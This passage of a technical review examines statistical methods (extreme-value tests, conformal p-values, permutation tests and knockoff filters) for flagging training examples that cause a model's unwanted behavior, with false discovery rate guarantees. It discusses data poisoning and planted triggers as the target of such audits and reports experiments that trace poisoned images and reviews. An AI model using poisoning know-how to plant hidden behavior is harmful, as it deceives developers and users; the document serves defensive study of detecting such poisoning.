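- If both tails are light, or if the set grows with the sample but more slowly, the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls exponentially.

To calculate a p-value, Konrad and Kuschnig first use the size of the set and the estimated tails to choose between the two distributions. They put the suspicious set aside, divide the remaining data into M blocks, find the most influential set in each block and fit the distribution to these block maxima. A small block tends to have a smaller maximum than the full sample, so for the Gumbel distribution they raise the location parameter by b · log M, where b is the scale. If a is the corrected location and δ the observed influence, then

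p = 1 − exp(−exp(−(δ − a)/b)).

They applied the test to a disputed finding that rugged terrain helps economies in Africa but not elsewhere. Earlier research had shown that the result loses statistical significance without the Seychelles and one other small country, but not whether this much influence was unusual. The test found the influence of the Seychelles excessive, both alone and combined with Rwanda, Eswatini or the Comoros. It did not find the joint influence of the Seychelles and Lesotho excessive (p = 0.216). Adding Lesotho reduced the set's influence from 0.077 to 0.046, and a pair needs more influence than a single country to be found excessive.

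Another example shows that a dramatic change in a result isn't necessarily excessive. In a dataset of 20,800 law students, Konrad and Kuschnig examined the coefficient for the racial category "Other", which had 378 relevant records. Removing 77 records changed the coefficient from −0.041 to 0.112, reversing its sign and leaving it statistically significant. Under their test, this was still within the range of normal variation. Removing a different set of 17 only moved the coefficient to −0.022, but this change was excessive, with a p-value of 0.019. The 77 records were about a fifth of the 378, and removing the most influential fifth can change an estimate a lot even in ordinary data. If a model's behavior changes after a developer deletes the most influential 20% of a fine-tuning set, that change may also be within the normal range.

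An excessive set may be an error, or it may be a genuine but unusual part of the data. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, removing one bird raised the estimated slope between head and leg length from 0.011 to 0.219. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone entered that bird's two measurements in the wrong columns. In a housing dataset, six of 506 observations accounted for most of the apparent effect of crime on house prices, with a p-value of 0.001. Konrad and Kuschnig advise investigating such sets before deciding whether to exclude them.

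### From one maximum to a list of flags

The extreme-value test replaces the normal curve with a distribution meant for tails, which makes it appealing for influence scores. But its proofs cover only linear regression and assume that the explanatory variables are independent of the residuals. Nobody has proved a corresponding result for scores that depend on a neural network's gradients. Even if the same distribution fitted those scores, a small p-value would be evidence only against the null hypothesis that the example's score is typical, not against the null hypothesis that removing the example changes nothing.

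A test of the maximum also gives a single p-value for a whole set, but doesn't show which examples in it are culprits. A developer could instead compare each example's score with the distribution of the largest score among innocent examples, and flag any above the 95th percentile. This would limit the probability of any false flags to 5%, but with independent scores it would be as strict as the Bonferroni correction. Controlling the FDR requires a p-value for each example.

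Those p-values must be accurate far into the tail, where a fitted distribution is least reliable. Konrad and Kuschnig list the p-value for the Seychelles as below 10⁻¹⁶, but their formula, with the fitted parameters they report, gives roughly one in a million. Either value leads to the same conclusion in a single test, but among a million innocent examples, one would be expected to have a p-value as low as one in a million by chance. The p-values also depend on how heavy the tail is. In the housing data, the estimated Fréchet tail is so heavy that doubling an already extreme influence makes it only about 11 times less likely.

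### What would a valid p-value require?

For a deep network, a developer can get a valid p-value by randomizing, as in a drug trial. To test the null hypothesis that including S makes no difference to how the trained models behave, the developer trains several models with S and several without it, using independent seeds, and measures how often each one misbehaves. They calculate the difference between the two groups' averages, then recalculate it for every other way of dividing the models into groups of the same sizes. The p-value is the share of all divisions, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real difference.

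This permutation test doesn't need a Hessian, a normal distribution or an accurate influence score. If S has no effect, every division is equally likely, however the seed noise is distributed. But the number of models limits how small the p-value can be. With three models in each group there are 20 divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 5%. With nine in each group there are 48,620, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00002. That would just meet the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for a list of 250 out of a million, but only if every model trained with S misbehaves more than every model trained without it.

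Training separate models for each of a million examples is infeasible. Subset retraining can reuse the same models for all examples, but it tests the average-effect null hypothesis. Its p-values also depend on each other because they come from the same models, and detecting small effects requires a very large number of models.

The developer must also retrain the models that include S, even though a model trained on all the data already exists. They probably chose the test prompts because that model failed on them. If a prompt causes a failure in half of all training runs, a new run on the same data has a 50% chance of removing the failure. Comparing the original model with one retrained without S would therefore attribute to S failures that were partly due to chance.

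Attribution is still useful for choosing what to test. A developer could use influence scores from the original model to pick 20 suspicious groups of examples, then test each group with new training runs. The p-values remain valid however poor the scores are, because the new seeds were not used in the selection. The correction also covers 20 tests instead of a million. Under Bonferroni, each group needs a p-value of at most 0.0025, which is possible with six models per side. If all the tests share the six models trained on the full data, this takes 126 training runs, which may be affordable for fine-tuning a small model. However, the guarantee covers only false flags among the 20 groups, and any responsible examples outside those groups stay in the data.

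## Can examples known to be clean supply the guarantee?

Retraining can test only a few suspicious groups. A developer with a clean reference set (examples known not to be culprits) can instead test every training example by comparing its score with theirs. A clean example would rarely score higher than all but four of 9,999 reference examples, and the developer can calculate how rarely without knowing the distribution of the scores. Statisticians call the result a conformal p-value.

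Conformal p-values combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keep the FDR at or below its target. But searching a million examples for the few hundred responsible for the behavior requires at least tens of thousands of clean examples, and the model must have trained on them in the same way as on the rest.

### From ranks to p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study what happens when many suspects share one clean set. For a suspect with score s and a clean set of n examples,

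p = (1 + number of clean examples that score at least s) / (n + 1).

In the example above, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005.

To see that this is a valid p-value, suppose the suspect is innocent and its score is exchangeable with the clean scores, meaning that reordering the n + 1 scores doesn't change their joint distribution. The suspect is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. (Ties can only raise the p-value.) The p-value is the rank divided by n + 1, so it is at most t only if the rank is at most t(n + 1). At most t(n + 1) ranks qualify, each with probability 1/(n + 1), so the p-value is at most t with probability at most t.

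The proof doesn't require a normal distribution or an accurate score. Even a useless score gives valid p-values, but they will rarely be small for culprits.

The suspects' p-values depend on each other because they are all computed from the same clean set. If the clean examples happen to have low scores, every suspect looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of any two innocent suspects have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). They prove that this dependence is a positive kind (PRDS) under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid, provided that the innocent suspects are independent of each other and of the clean set. The FDR is then at most q times the share of innocent examples, however small the clean set is.

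Other procedures, such as Fisher's combination test, are less robust. This test adds up the evidence from all the p-values to check whether a dataset contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that when its nominal false alarm rate is 5%, the true rate approaches 20.5% with three suspects per clean example, and their formula gives 37% with 25.

### How many clean examples are enough?

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), even if the suspect outscores every clean example. To flag k of m suspects at level q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs p-values of at most qk/m. A list of k flags is therefore possible only if

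n + 1 ≥ m / (qk).

The table applies this limit at q = 10%.

| Suspects | Length of list | Clean examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 155,000,000 | 250 | 6,200,000 |

Shorter lists need more clean examples, so the requirement is hardest to meet when culprits are rarest. The requirement is also only a minimum. With 40,000 clean examples, each of the 250 flagged examples has to outscore all 40,000. With 400,000, an example can still be flagged if up to nine clean examples outscore it.

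Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, show that the same formula roughly determines power. If someone who knew the true distribution of innocent scores could detect k culprits, the procedure comes close to that person's power once n reaches about m/(qk). They also prove that when n is much smaller than m, no procedure that uses only the scores and the clean sample can both control the FDR and match that power for every possible distribution.

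Some fields can produce clean examples easily. Mary and Roquain describe a search for faint galaxies among about 3.3 million candidate peaks. Astronomers built a reference set of about the same size by turning the local minima in the same images upside down. This would work for influence scores only if the scores of clean examples were symmetric around zero, and nothing ensures that they are.

A developer can also run fewer tests by testing whole datasets instead of individual examples. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) combines the p-values within each dataset to test whether its share of outliers exceeds a chosen threshold, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the datasets. For training data, this could identify suspicious websites, but not which examples within them are responsible.

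### The model must have trained on the clean examples

In ordinary outlier detection, the clean examples only have to come from the same source as the harmless examples being tested. In attribution, the model must also have trained on the clean examples, because training on an example changes its score. Loss is lower on text the model trained on, and the gradient is usually smaller. If the score depends on gradient size, clean text the model has never seen may score too high, making culprits look ordinary by comparison. If the score depends on the loss itself, every training example can look suspicious instead.

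The clean examples should also match the suspects in everything else about training that could affect the score, such as when the model saw them and how many times. Clean examples that a developer adds in a short extra round of training, after noticing the problem, don't meet this condition.

The simplest way to make the clean examples exchangeable with the innocent suspects is to draw the clean set at random from the training data and have someone remove any culprits. This works however the scores arise, so it also helps with near-duplicates. *Beyond Validity* (2026), which studies the power of conformal outlier detection, states the usual assumption that the outliers may depend on each other but the innocent suspects must be independent draws from the same distribution as the clean set. A million scores from one model, including those of near-identical web pages, violate this assumption.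 But Mary and Roquain's proof requires only exchangeability, so a random draw is enough.

The guarantee then applies to innocent examples on average, not to each one. An innocent page that quotes the attacker's trigger may have one of the highest scores in the dataset, and it would be flagged with almost any random clean set. But if a million examples include 300 such pages, a random clean set of 40,000 will contain about 12 of them. Those 12 would raise the p-values of everything that scores lower, and the procedure would probably flag nothing. This protects the FDR but reduces power. A hand-picked clean set without such pages would give small p-values to all 300.

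Someone also has to identify which examples are clean. Records can show that nobody planted an example, and a reader can often tell whether it contains bad advice, but neither can establish that removing it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A conformal p-value therefore tests only whether an example's score is typical among the comparison examples.

### When the clean set covers other topics

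Developers may prefer to take clean examples from a source they trust, such as an encyclopedia, while the suspects include forum posts and program code. Suppose the scores of the clean examples and the innocent suspects follow normal distributions with the same spread, but the innocent suspects' average is half a standard deviation higher. That difference might be hard to notice, yet the cut-off of 0.000025 for a list of 250 would flag about 190 of a million innocent suspects instead of 25.

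One remedy is to use a separate clean set for each source. But the resolution limit then applies to each set, so ten sources would need 40,000 clean examples each to reach the same cut-off. Another remedy is to give more weight to clean examples that resemble the suspects. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) has a chapter on weighted methods of this kind.

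*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares each suspect mainly with similar examples. In one illustration, bike rentals peak around 8:00 and 18:00, so whether a count is unusual depends on the time of day. The method first estimates how extreme each score is among similar examples, then ranks the suspect's result among those of the clean examples. Focusing on similar examples leaves fewer to learn from, so the method also uses the other suspects, with weights meant to correct for the outliers among them.

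For training data, the characteristic could be topic or length, so the method would, for example, compare short responses mainly with other short responses. But the resulting p-values lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs. Wu and colleagues replace it with a procedure that recalculates the other suspects' p-values for each suspect, which means about a trillion p-values for a million suspects. Their FDR proof still assumes that the clean set and the suspects have the same mix of characteristics, although they report that the method tolerated some differences in experiments. Localization therefore makes comparisons fairer within a mixed dataset, but it doesn't justify using an encyclopedia as the clean set for forum posts.

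### Hidden culprits in the clean set

A random sample of 40,000 examples from a million with 250 culprits will contain about ten culprits, and a reviewer may miss some. If the missed culprits score high, as culprits should, they raise the p-values of lower-scoring suspects, which reduces both the false positive rate and power.

In the worst case, the clean set contains the same share of culprits as the suspects. The two groups are then exchangeable as a whole, so the p-values give no evidence that the suspects include any culprits. Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, ran into this problem when they used conformal p-values to find wrong numbers in simulated data. They generated 200 examples each for training a random forest, for the reference set and for testing, and shifted 10% of the test values by a fixed amount. They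 scored each example by its prediction error, adjusted for the uncertainty of the prediction. They set the FDR target at 10% and repeated each experiment 50 times.

With a shift of −3 and no errors in the training and reference sets, the method found 71% of the wrong values. When 10% of the values in those sets were also wrong, it found 5%, and the FDR fell from 13% to 1%.

Even the 5% probably came from a flaw in the p-values, which omit the 1 that should be added to the numerator. A test value that scores higher than the whole reference set then has a p-value of zero, and the procedure flags it automatically. If the two sets have the same composition, this happens to about one of the 200 test values on average, and one of 20 wrong values is 5%. The same omission could explain why the FDR was above its 10% target with clean data, and as high as 35% for the smallest shifts. With the correct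 formula, the procedure would flag either nothing or at least ten values.

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found the same loss of power on nine real datasets and tested ways to recover it. The table shows averages over six image datasets, with 3% outliers in the reference set and a target false positive rate of 1%.

| Reference set | False positive rate | Power relative to no cleaning |
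|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1 |
| All outliers removed (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.55 |
| Top-scoring 3% removed without checking | 2.7% | 2.79 |
| Top-scoring 50 checked, outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.52 |
| 50 examples chosen at random, outliers removed | 0% | 0 |

Removing the highest-scoring reference examples without checking them also removes innocent ones, so the remaining examples make innocent suspects look too unusual. The 50 random examples fail because p-values computed from them can't fall below the resolution limit of 1/51. Label-Trim, the method Bashari and colleagues recommend, checks the 50 highest-scoring reference examples and removes only the confirmed outliers, which recovers nearly all the lost power.

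Their proof that Label-Trim is approximately valid allows at most α(n + 1) checks, where α is the p-value cut-off and n is the number of reference examples. With 40,000 reference examples and a cut-off of 0.000025, this allows one check. A simple argument covers any number of checks, provided the reviewer makes no mistakes. Label-Trim never removes an innocent example, so any culprits left in the set never reduce the numerator of the p-value. They can make the p-value too small only by enlarging the denominator, and ten culprits in 40,000 examples enlarge it by 0.025%. This holds even if the hidden culprits have low scores, the case in which Bashari and colleagues warn that contamination can raise the false positive rate.

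The argument takes the scores as given. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that the error rate can also exceed its target if the score is trained partly on the hidden outliers, or if the contamination is deliberate.

So a developer could draw 40,000 or more training examples at random and read only the 50 or 100 with the highest scores. But a reviewer who can recognize culprits reliably enough for this could also read the 250 flagged examples, which would reveal the FDP directly. The clean set is more useful when developers can use records, instead of reading the examples, to establish that they are innocent. But good records usually cover only certain sources, so the clean set may differ in topic from the suspects.

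### A working system for a related question

The closest working system is PTDI, from *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether particular texts were in a language model's training set, for example to support a copyright claim. According to their summary for the ICML 2026 conference, PTDI aims to identify a set of likely training examples instead of proving membership one example at a time. The null hypothesis for each text is that the model did not train on it. The reference set is made up of texts the model can't have seen, such as unpublished documents or news from after its training ended. PTDI has four steps.

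1. Score every text by how familiar it seems to the model. One score, MIN-K%, looks at the tokens in the text that the model found least likely.
2. Compute a conformal p-value for each candidate from the unseen texts.
3. Estimate what share of the candidates is unseen. Storey's method would count all p-values above a fixed value such as 0.5, while PTDI uses their density near 1, where few training texts fall.
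4. Multiply every p-value by this share and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of candidates grows, and it assumes that the unseen texts resemble the unseen candidates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large difference between the two could invalidate it.

PTDI was tested on six datasets, including Wikipedia text, research papers, news and images, with language models of up to 20 billion parameters and two models that also process images. Its false discovery rate stayed at or below the target throughout. In one comparison with a target of 5%, PTDI had a rate of 4.9%, compared with 13.1% for a method based on knockoffs.

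The third step is meant to increase power. With GPT-NeoX-20B, MIN-K% and a target of 50%, it raised power on the Wikipedia dataset from 52% to 86%. But a 50% target allows half the list to be wrong, and if at least half the candidates had been training texts, flagging every candidate would have met that target with 100% power. At a target of 10%, power rose only from 1.7% to 6.1%. Like Storey's method, the step would add almost no power in a search for rare culprits.

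PTDI in its current form can't identify which examples caused a behavior, because it only tests whether the model trained on them. In an attribution audit, the model has trained on every candidate example, so PTDI's null hypothesis is false for all of them and it could correctly flag the entire training set. To adapt it, a developer would have to replace the familiarity score with an influence score, and the unseen texts with clean examples that the model did train on.

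### Bounds that hold at every cut-off

An FDR guarantee from conformal p-values holds on average over possible clean sets as well as over suspects, but a developer usually has only one clean set. Liu and colleagues found that the proportion of false discoveries in PTDI's lists varied more when the set of unseen texts was small. Bates and colleagues show that, at a fixed p-value cut-off α, the false positive rate varies between clean sets of n examples with a relative spread of roughly 1/√(nα).

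With 40,000 clean examples and a cut-off of 0.000025, nα is 1, so the spread is as large as the average. A million innocent suspects would produce 25 false flags on average, but more than 75 in about one audit in 20. In those audits, the list's FDP would be above 23% even if it also contained all 250 culprits.

Bates and colleagues therefore also derive larger p-values that are valid for at least 90% of clean sets. The smallest possible p-value rises from about 1/n to about 4.6/n, so flagging 250 of a million training examples would require at least 184,000 clean examples instead of 40,000.

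*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) bounds the FDP of the actual list at every cut-off at once. This lets a developer look at the results before choosing a cut-off, which would invalidate an ordinary FDR guarantee. The method works because, under exchangeability, the joint distribution of the innocent p-values depends only on ranks, so a developer can simulate it with random numbers without knowing anything about the scores.

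1. Draw n random numbers for the clean set and m for the suspects, compute the p-values, and plot the share of p-values at or below each cut-off t.
2. Repeat this many times and find a curve G(t) that lies above the whole plot in 90% of the simulations.
3. For the real data, multiply G(t) by m to bound the number of false flags at cut-off t, then divide by the number of flags.

With 90% confidence, the true FDP is below this bound at every cut-off. Two refinements tighten the bound. One uses the fact that adding ten examples to a list can't add more than ten false flags. The other estimates an upper limit on the number of innocent suspects, which helps little when nearly all suspects are innocent.

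In a simulation with 1,000 clean examples and 1,000 suspects, of which 10% were outliers, the bound held at every cut-off in 96 of 100 trials. In a test on real drug data, it held in 92 of 100. Song and colleagues also simulated an analyst who starts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 5% and raises q until the list is long enough. The final q was often below the true FDP, while the bound consistently stayed above it.

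This flexibility makes the bound looser at any single cut-off. With 40,000 clean examples and a million suspects, a bound for the cut-off of 0.000025 alone would be about 58 false flags at 90% confidence, or 21% of a list of 275. With 400,000 clean examples, it would be about 38, or 14%. A bound that holds for all cut-offs is higher, by an amount that depends on the shape of G(t), which the developer has to choose in advance. Song and colleagues kept G(t) flat below a cut-off of 0.01 in their main experiments. For a million suspects, that would make the bound at least 10,000 false flags at every smaller cut-off, so the developer would have to fit G(t) down to much smaller cut-offs.

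## How do knockoffs control false flags?

Unlike conformal p-values, which require thousands of clean examples that the model trained on, the knockoff filter requires none. It gives every suspect example an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has no effect on the model but is otherwise statistically interchangeable with the original. If 20 knockoffs look influential by chance, about 20 innocent originals probably do too, so counting these knockoffs gives an estimate of the number of false flags.

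Good knockoffs are usually hard to make because they require knowing how all the variables vary together. Subset retraining is an exception because the experimenter decides by coin flips which examples each model trains on, so a second set of coin flips provides perfect knockoffs. The FDR guarantee is then exact, however strongly the scores depend on each other. But the method takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, and at a target FDR of 10%, the standard version can't flag fewer than ten examples unless it flags none.

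### Originals against copies

Candès, Fan and colleagues developed model-X knockoffs, the general version of the method, in *Panning for Gold* (2016). It starts from repeated observations of an outcome and many variables. In subset retraining, each observation is one trained model, the outcome is how strongly that model shows the unwanted behavior, and variable j indicates whether the model trained on example j. The null hypothesis for example j is that the outcome is independent of variable j, given all the other variables.

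The knockoffs have to meet two conditions:

- Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged.
- Given the original variables, the knockoffs contain no information about the outcome. Anyone who makes them without looking at the outcomes meets this condition.

Candès and colleagues prove that swapping innocent variables with their knockoffs leaves the distribution unchanged even when the outcomes are known. An analyst who saw all the data but not the column labels could therefore only guess which of an innocent example's two columns was the original.

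The analyst next fits any model to the originals and knockoffs together and gives each column an importance score. The statistic W for training example j is the original's score minus the knockoff's score. Other formulas work as long as swapping the two columns reverses the sign of that W and leaves every other W unchanged. A large positive W is evidence against the null hypothesis.

For innocent examples, the signs of the W's behave like independent fair coin flips, whatever the sizes of the W's. *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs* (Janson and Su, 2015) calls such a sign a one-bit p-value. The scores may depend on each other in any way, so the analyst doesn't need the independence or positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires.

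To choose a cut-off t, the analyst uses the fact that about as many innocent examples have a W of at least t as have a W of −t or less. The second number can't exceed the total number of examples with a W of −t or less, which the analyst can count. This gives

estimated FDP at t = (1 + number of examples with W ≤ −t) / (number of examples with W ≥ t).

The filter takes the smallest t at which this estimate is at most q and flags every example with a W of at least t.

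The proof that this controls the FDR is short. Let R be the number of flags, V the number of false flags, and L the number of innocent examples with a W of −t or less. Then

V/R = V/(1 + L) · (1 + L)/R.

The choice of t keeps the last factor at or below q. The factor before it compares heads with tails. For n fair coin flips, the number of heads divided by one plus the number of tails averages 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is below 1. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014), which introduced the method for linear regression, showed that the average stays at or below 1 even though the cut-off depends on the data. The FDR is therefore at most q.

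Candès and colleagues also describe how to compute an ordinary p-value by redrawing one variable many times, recomputing its importance score each time, and counting how often a redrawn version scores at least as high as the original. Reaching a p-value of 0.000025, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for a list of 250 examples out of a million, would take about 40,000 redraws per example. The knockoff filter needs only one redraw per example because it pools the signs of many examples.

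### Coin flips as knockoffs

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, applied the filter to subset retraining. They measure an example's contribution by its average marginal effect (AME), which is the average change in the model's behavior from adding the example to a random subset of the other training examples. To form each subset, they pick a probability p at random from a list such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then include each of the other examples with probability p. If p is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the AME equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team.

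Varying the inclusion probability p helps when harmful examples can substitute for each other. In one experiment with 50 poisoned images, removing a random half of the training data did not weaken the attack, so a single image could affect it only in smaller subsets. The average effect of each of the ten near-identical web pages discussed earlier rises from 0.2% of the full effect in random halves to about 3.6% over the four inclusion probabilities above. In a test on handwritten digits, fixing p at 50% instead of varying it lowered recall from 79% to 8% with the same number of models.

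The procedure has five steps:

1. For each model, draw p, include each training example with probability p, train the model and record how strongly it gives the unwanted output.
2. For each model and each example, flip another coin with the same p. These flips are the knockoffs, and they play no part in training.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the models' behavior from the original flips, the knockoff flips and the value of p. Lin and colleagues use LASSO, a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero.
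4. Compute W for each example as its coefficient minus its knockoff's coefficient, counting negative coefficients as zero.
5. Choose the cut-off from the W's and flag the examples above it.

The knockoffs meet the swap condition exactly. Once p is fixed, the original and knockoff flips for a given model are independent and have the same probability of heads, so swapping any original with its knockoff leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The knockoff flips have to use the same p as the originals. Otherwise, an innocent example could look more influential than its copy just because models with a high p also trained on more culprits.

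Seed noise needs no separate treatment, because it affects the outcomes and not the coin flips. The FDR guarantee also holds when the regression is inaccurate. Lin and colleagues prove that if only k of N examples have any effect, LASSO can estimate the effects well from a number of models proportional to k · log N, which may be far below N. If the effects are spread across many examples, the estimates will be worse and the filter will probably find fewer of those examples.

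The knockoff guarantee uses a slightly unusual null hypothesis, however. *Panning for Gold* has an example that also applies to training data. Suppose a behavior appears only when a model trains on exactly one of two examples, and each is included with probability one half. Adding either example produces the behavior as often as it removes it, so both have an average effect of zero. But together they determine the behavior, so the knockoff null hypothesis is false for both, and flagging them would be correct. The guarantee therefore limits flags on examples that have no effect in any subset, not on all examples whose average effect is zero. Like any test of exactly zero effect, it also allows flags on examples with negligible effects.

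### How well it found planted examples

Lin and colleagues poisoned image, handwriting and text datasets, then asked which training examples caused particular mistakes on poisoned test inputs. For some datasets they tested groups of examples, such as all images from one web source. The table averages results over several mistakes per dataset. For the last four rows, they saved time by briefly fine-tuning the full model on each subset instead of training a new one.

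| Data | Examples or groups | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | about 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| Small photographs | 49,970 | 20 | about 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| Small photographs, subtle attack | 4,960 | 10 | about 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, by writer | 3,578 | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| Small photographs, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | about 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
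| Small photographs, fine-tuned | 49,970 | 20 | about 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| ImageNet photographs, by web source, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Amazon book reviews, by user group, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | about 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The average FDP was thus below 5% in every setting, even where only one image in 2,500 was poisoned. On the same kind of data, influence functions placed only two of 20 poisoned images among their top 190, an FDP of 99%. When the researchers planted three attacks of 20 images each in one dataset, the knockoff method also traced mistakes to the right attack with a precision of 96–97%.

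The first row took 12,500 training runs for 50,000 small images, or about 16 days of computing at the reported 108.5 seconds per model. Fine-tuning took 7.9 seconds per model, but it changes the null hypothesis. Every model has already trained on all the data, so the method tests whether seeing an example again during a short final round affects the behavior.

Lin and colleagues counted a flag as correct if the example was poisoned, so these figures don't test the knockoff null hypothesis directly. An ordinary image that contributed to a mistake would count as a false flag. They also left empty lists out of the average precision, which makes the method look worse, because the FDR counts an empty list as having no false flags. A more serious limitation is that one set of models can be used for any number of test inputs, and an average over mistakes traced with the same models shows less about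 how the FDP varies between repetitions of the whole experiment.

Much of the accuracy came from LASSO. When the researchers skipped the knockoffs and flagged every example with a positive coefficient, precision in the first row was already 88.3%, with a recall of 60.9%. Replacing LASSO with a simple comparison of models that did and didn't train on each example gave a precision of only 28.5% at the same recall. Adding knockoffs to LASSO raised precision by 8.6 percentage points and lowered recall by 6.5. Knockoffs helped most when there were too few models for a reliable regression, because precision stayed high with them but fell without them.

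The researchers also applied the method to ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, where nobody had planted a cause for the model's prediction. LASSO hadn't finished after an hour for four of the 39 photographs, possibly because no small set of training images explained the prediction. When the method flagged images, removing them and retraining lowered the model's confidence in its original answer but often left the answer unchanged.

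### Guarantees for short lists

The "+1" in the estimated FDP makes short lists impossible. Even if no knockoff beats its original, the estimate for a list of R flags is 1/R, so at q = 10% the filter must flag at least ten examples or none. Suppose there are five culprits, and they have the five highest W's. The filter can return a list of ten only if the next five innocent examples all beat their knockoffs, which has a probability of 1 in 32, and half of that list would be false. In nearly all other cases, the filter returns nothing.

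Lin and colleagues therefore drop the +1, because the relaxed version works better when there are few culprits. The price is a weaker guarantee. The cut-off now keeps L/R at or below q, so 1 + L is at most q(R + 1/q), and the same proof gives

average of V / (R + 1/q) ≤ q.

The formula printed in the paper has true flags in the numerator, apparently by mistake. At q = 10%, the guarantee limits the share of false flags calculated after adding ten imaginary correct flags to every list. A method that always returned a single false flag would satisfy this guarantee, since 1/11 is about 9%.

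The table shows how high the FDR could be at q = 10% if every list had the given length.

| Flags in every list | Relaxed version | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | no list possible |
| 5 | 30% | no list possible |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 25 | 14% | 10% |
| 250 | 10.4% | 10% |

The difference hardly matters for a list of 250, but it matters a great deal when a behavior has no culprits. In that case, if LASSO gives any positive coefficients, the largest W in absolute value is equally likely to favor an original or a knockoff, and the relaxed filter flags the example if it favors the original. Audits of such behaviors would therefore produce an entirely false list at least half the time, compared with about one time in 1,000 for the exact version.

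Lin and colleagues set q to 0 for their main results, so those results don't depend on this guarantee. At that setting 1/q is infinite, and the relaxed guarantee doesn't limit false flags. The rule is still very strict, because it flags only examples whose W is larger than the biggest margin by which any knockoff beat its original.

This is the strictest case of a procedure by Janson and Su, which goes through the examples from the largest absolute W down and stops when a knockoff has won for the vth time. Fair coin flips give v heads on average before the vth tail, so the procedure makes at most v false flags on average. Janson and Su worked with linear regression, but their argument uses only the coin-flip property of the signs. Candès and colleagues note that the procedure extends to model-X knockoffs.

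With v = 1, a developer will therefore get at most one false flag on average, however large the dataset is. The chance of at least one false flag can be as high as 50%, but the chance of five or more is at most about 3%. The experimental results fit this limit. In the first row, a recall of 54.4% means about 27 true flags per list, so a precision of 96.9% implies slightly less than one false flag.

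A larger v allows longer lists. With v = 4, for example, the chance of ten or more false flags is below 5%. Lin and colleagues found that raising q above 0 added little recall and lowered precision considerably, so most of the remaining culprits in their data probably didn't stand out from the innocent images.

Using several knockoffs per example can make short lists possible without weakening the guarantee. An innocent example beats all K of its knockoffs with probability 1/(K + 1), compared with one half when it has a single knockoff. *Summary Statistics Knockoffs Inference with Family-wise Error Rate Control* (2023) uses this to improve on Janson and Su's procedure. If a developer gives every example 19 knockoffs and stops the first time an original fails to beat all of its knockoffs, the chance of any false flag is at most 5%. The list could then consist of just five culprits.

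The exact FDR version improves in the same way. With K knockoffs per example, an innocent example's odds of winning are 1 to K instead of even, so the developer can divide the estimated FDP by K. This lowers the minimum length of a list from 1/q to 1/(Kq). At q = 10%, the minimum is five examples with two knockoffs per example, and one example with ten knockoffs.

Constructing several knockoffs can be difficult in ordinary regression. *Controlling the FDR in variable selection via multiple knockoffs* (2019) finds that the intuitive way of extending Barber and Candès' construction reduces power and isn't always applicable. With coin flips, the developer can make more knockoffs by flipping more coins, without training more models. But 19 knockoffs for each of 50,000 images would give the regression a million columns, and weak culprits would have more competitors.

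A new set of coin flips can also produce a different list from the same models. A developer who tried several sets and kept the longest list would lose the guarantee, though e-values are a valid way to combine the results.

### A looser check on ImageNet classes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, used knockoffs to judge a ranking, not to choose a cut-off. They studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then adapted to a second task. To find out which ImageNet classes help with the second task, they trained 7,540 models, each on 500 randomly chosen classes. For each class, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it.

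For the check, they drew 1,000 artificial classes with the same kind of random inclusion and ranked real and artificial classes together. They called the artificial classes' share of the top 100 the false discovery rate. For every second task they tried, this share generally fell as they used more models, and it was still falling at 6,000 models.

Their measure, the share of artificial classes among the top-ranked ones, is lower than the false discovery proportion (FDP) that the knockoff argument implies. If 20 of the top 100 classes are artificial, their measure gives 20%, but about 20 of the 80 real classes are probably there by chance too, so the FDP is about 25%. If 50 are artificial, their measure gives 50%, but the ranking is no better than chance and the FDP is about 100%.

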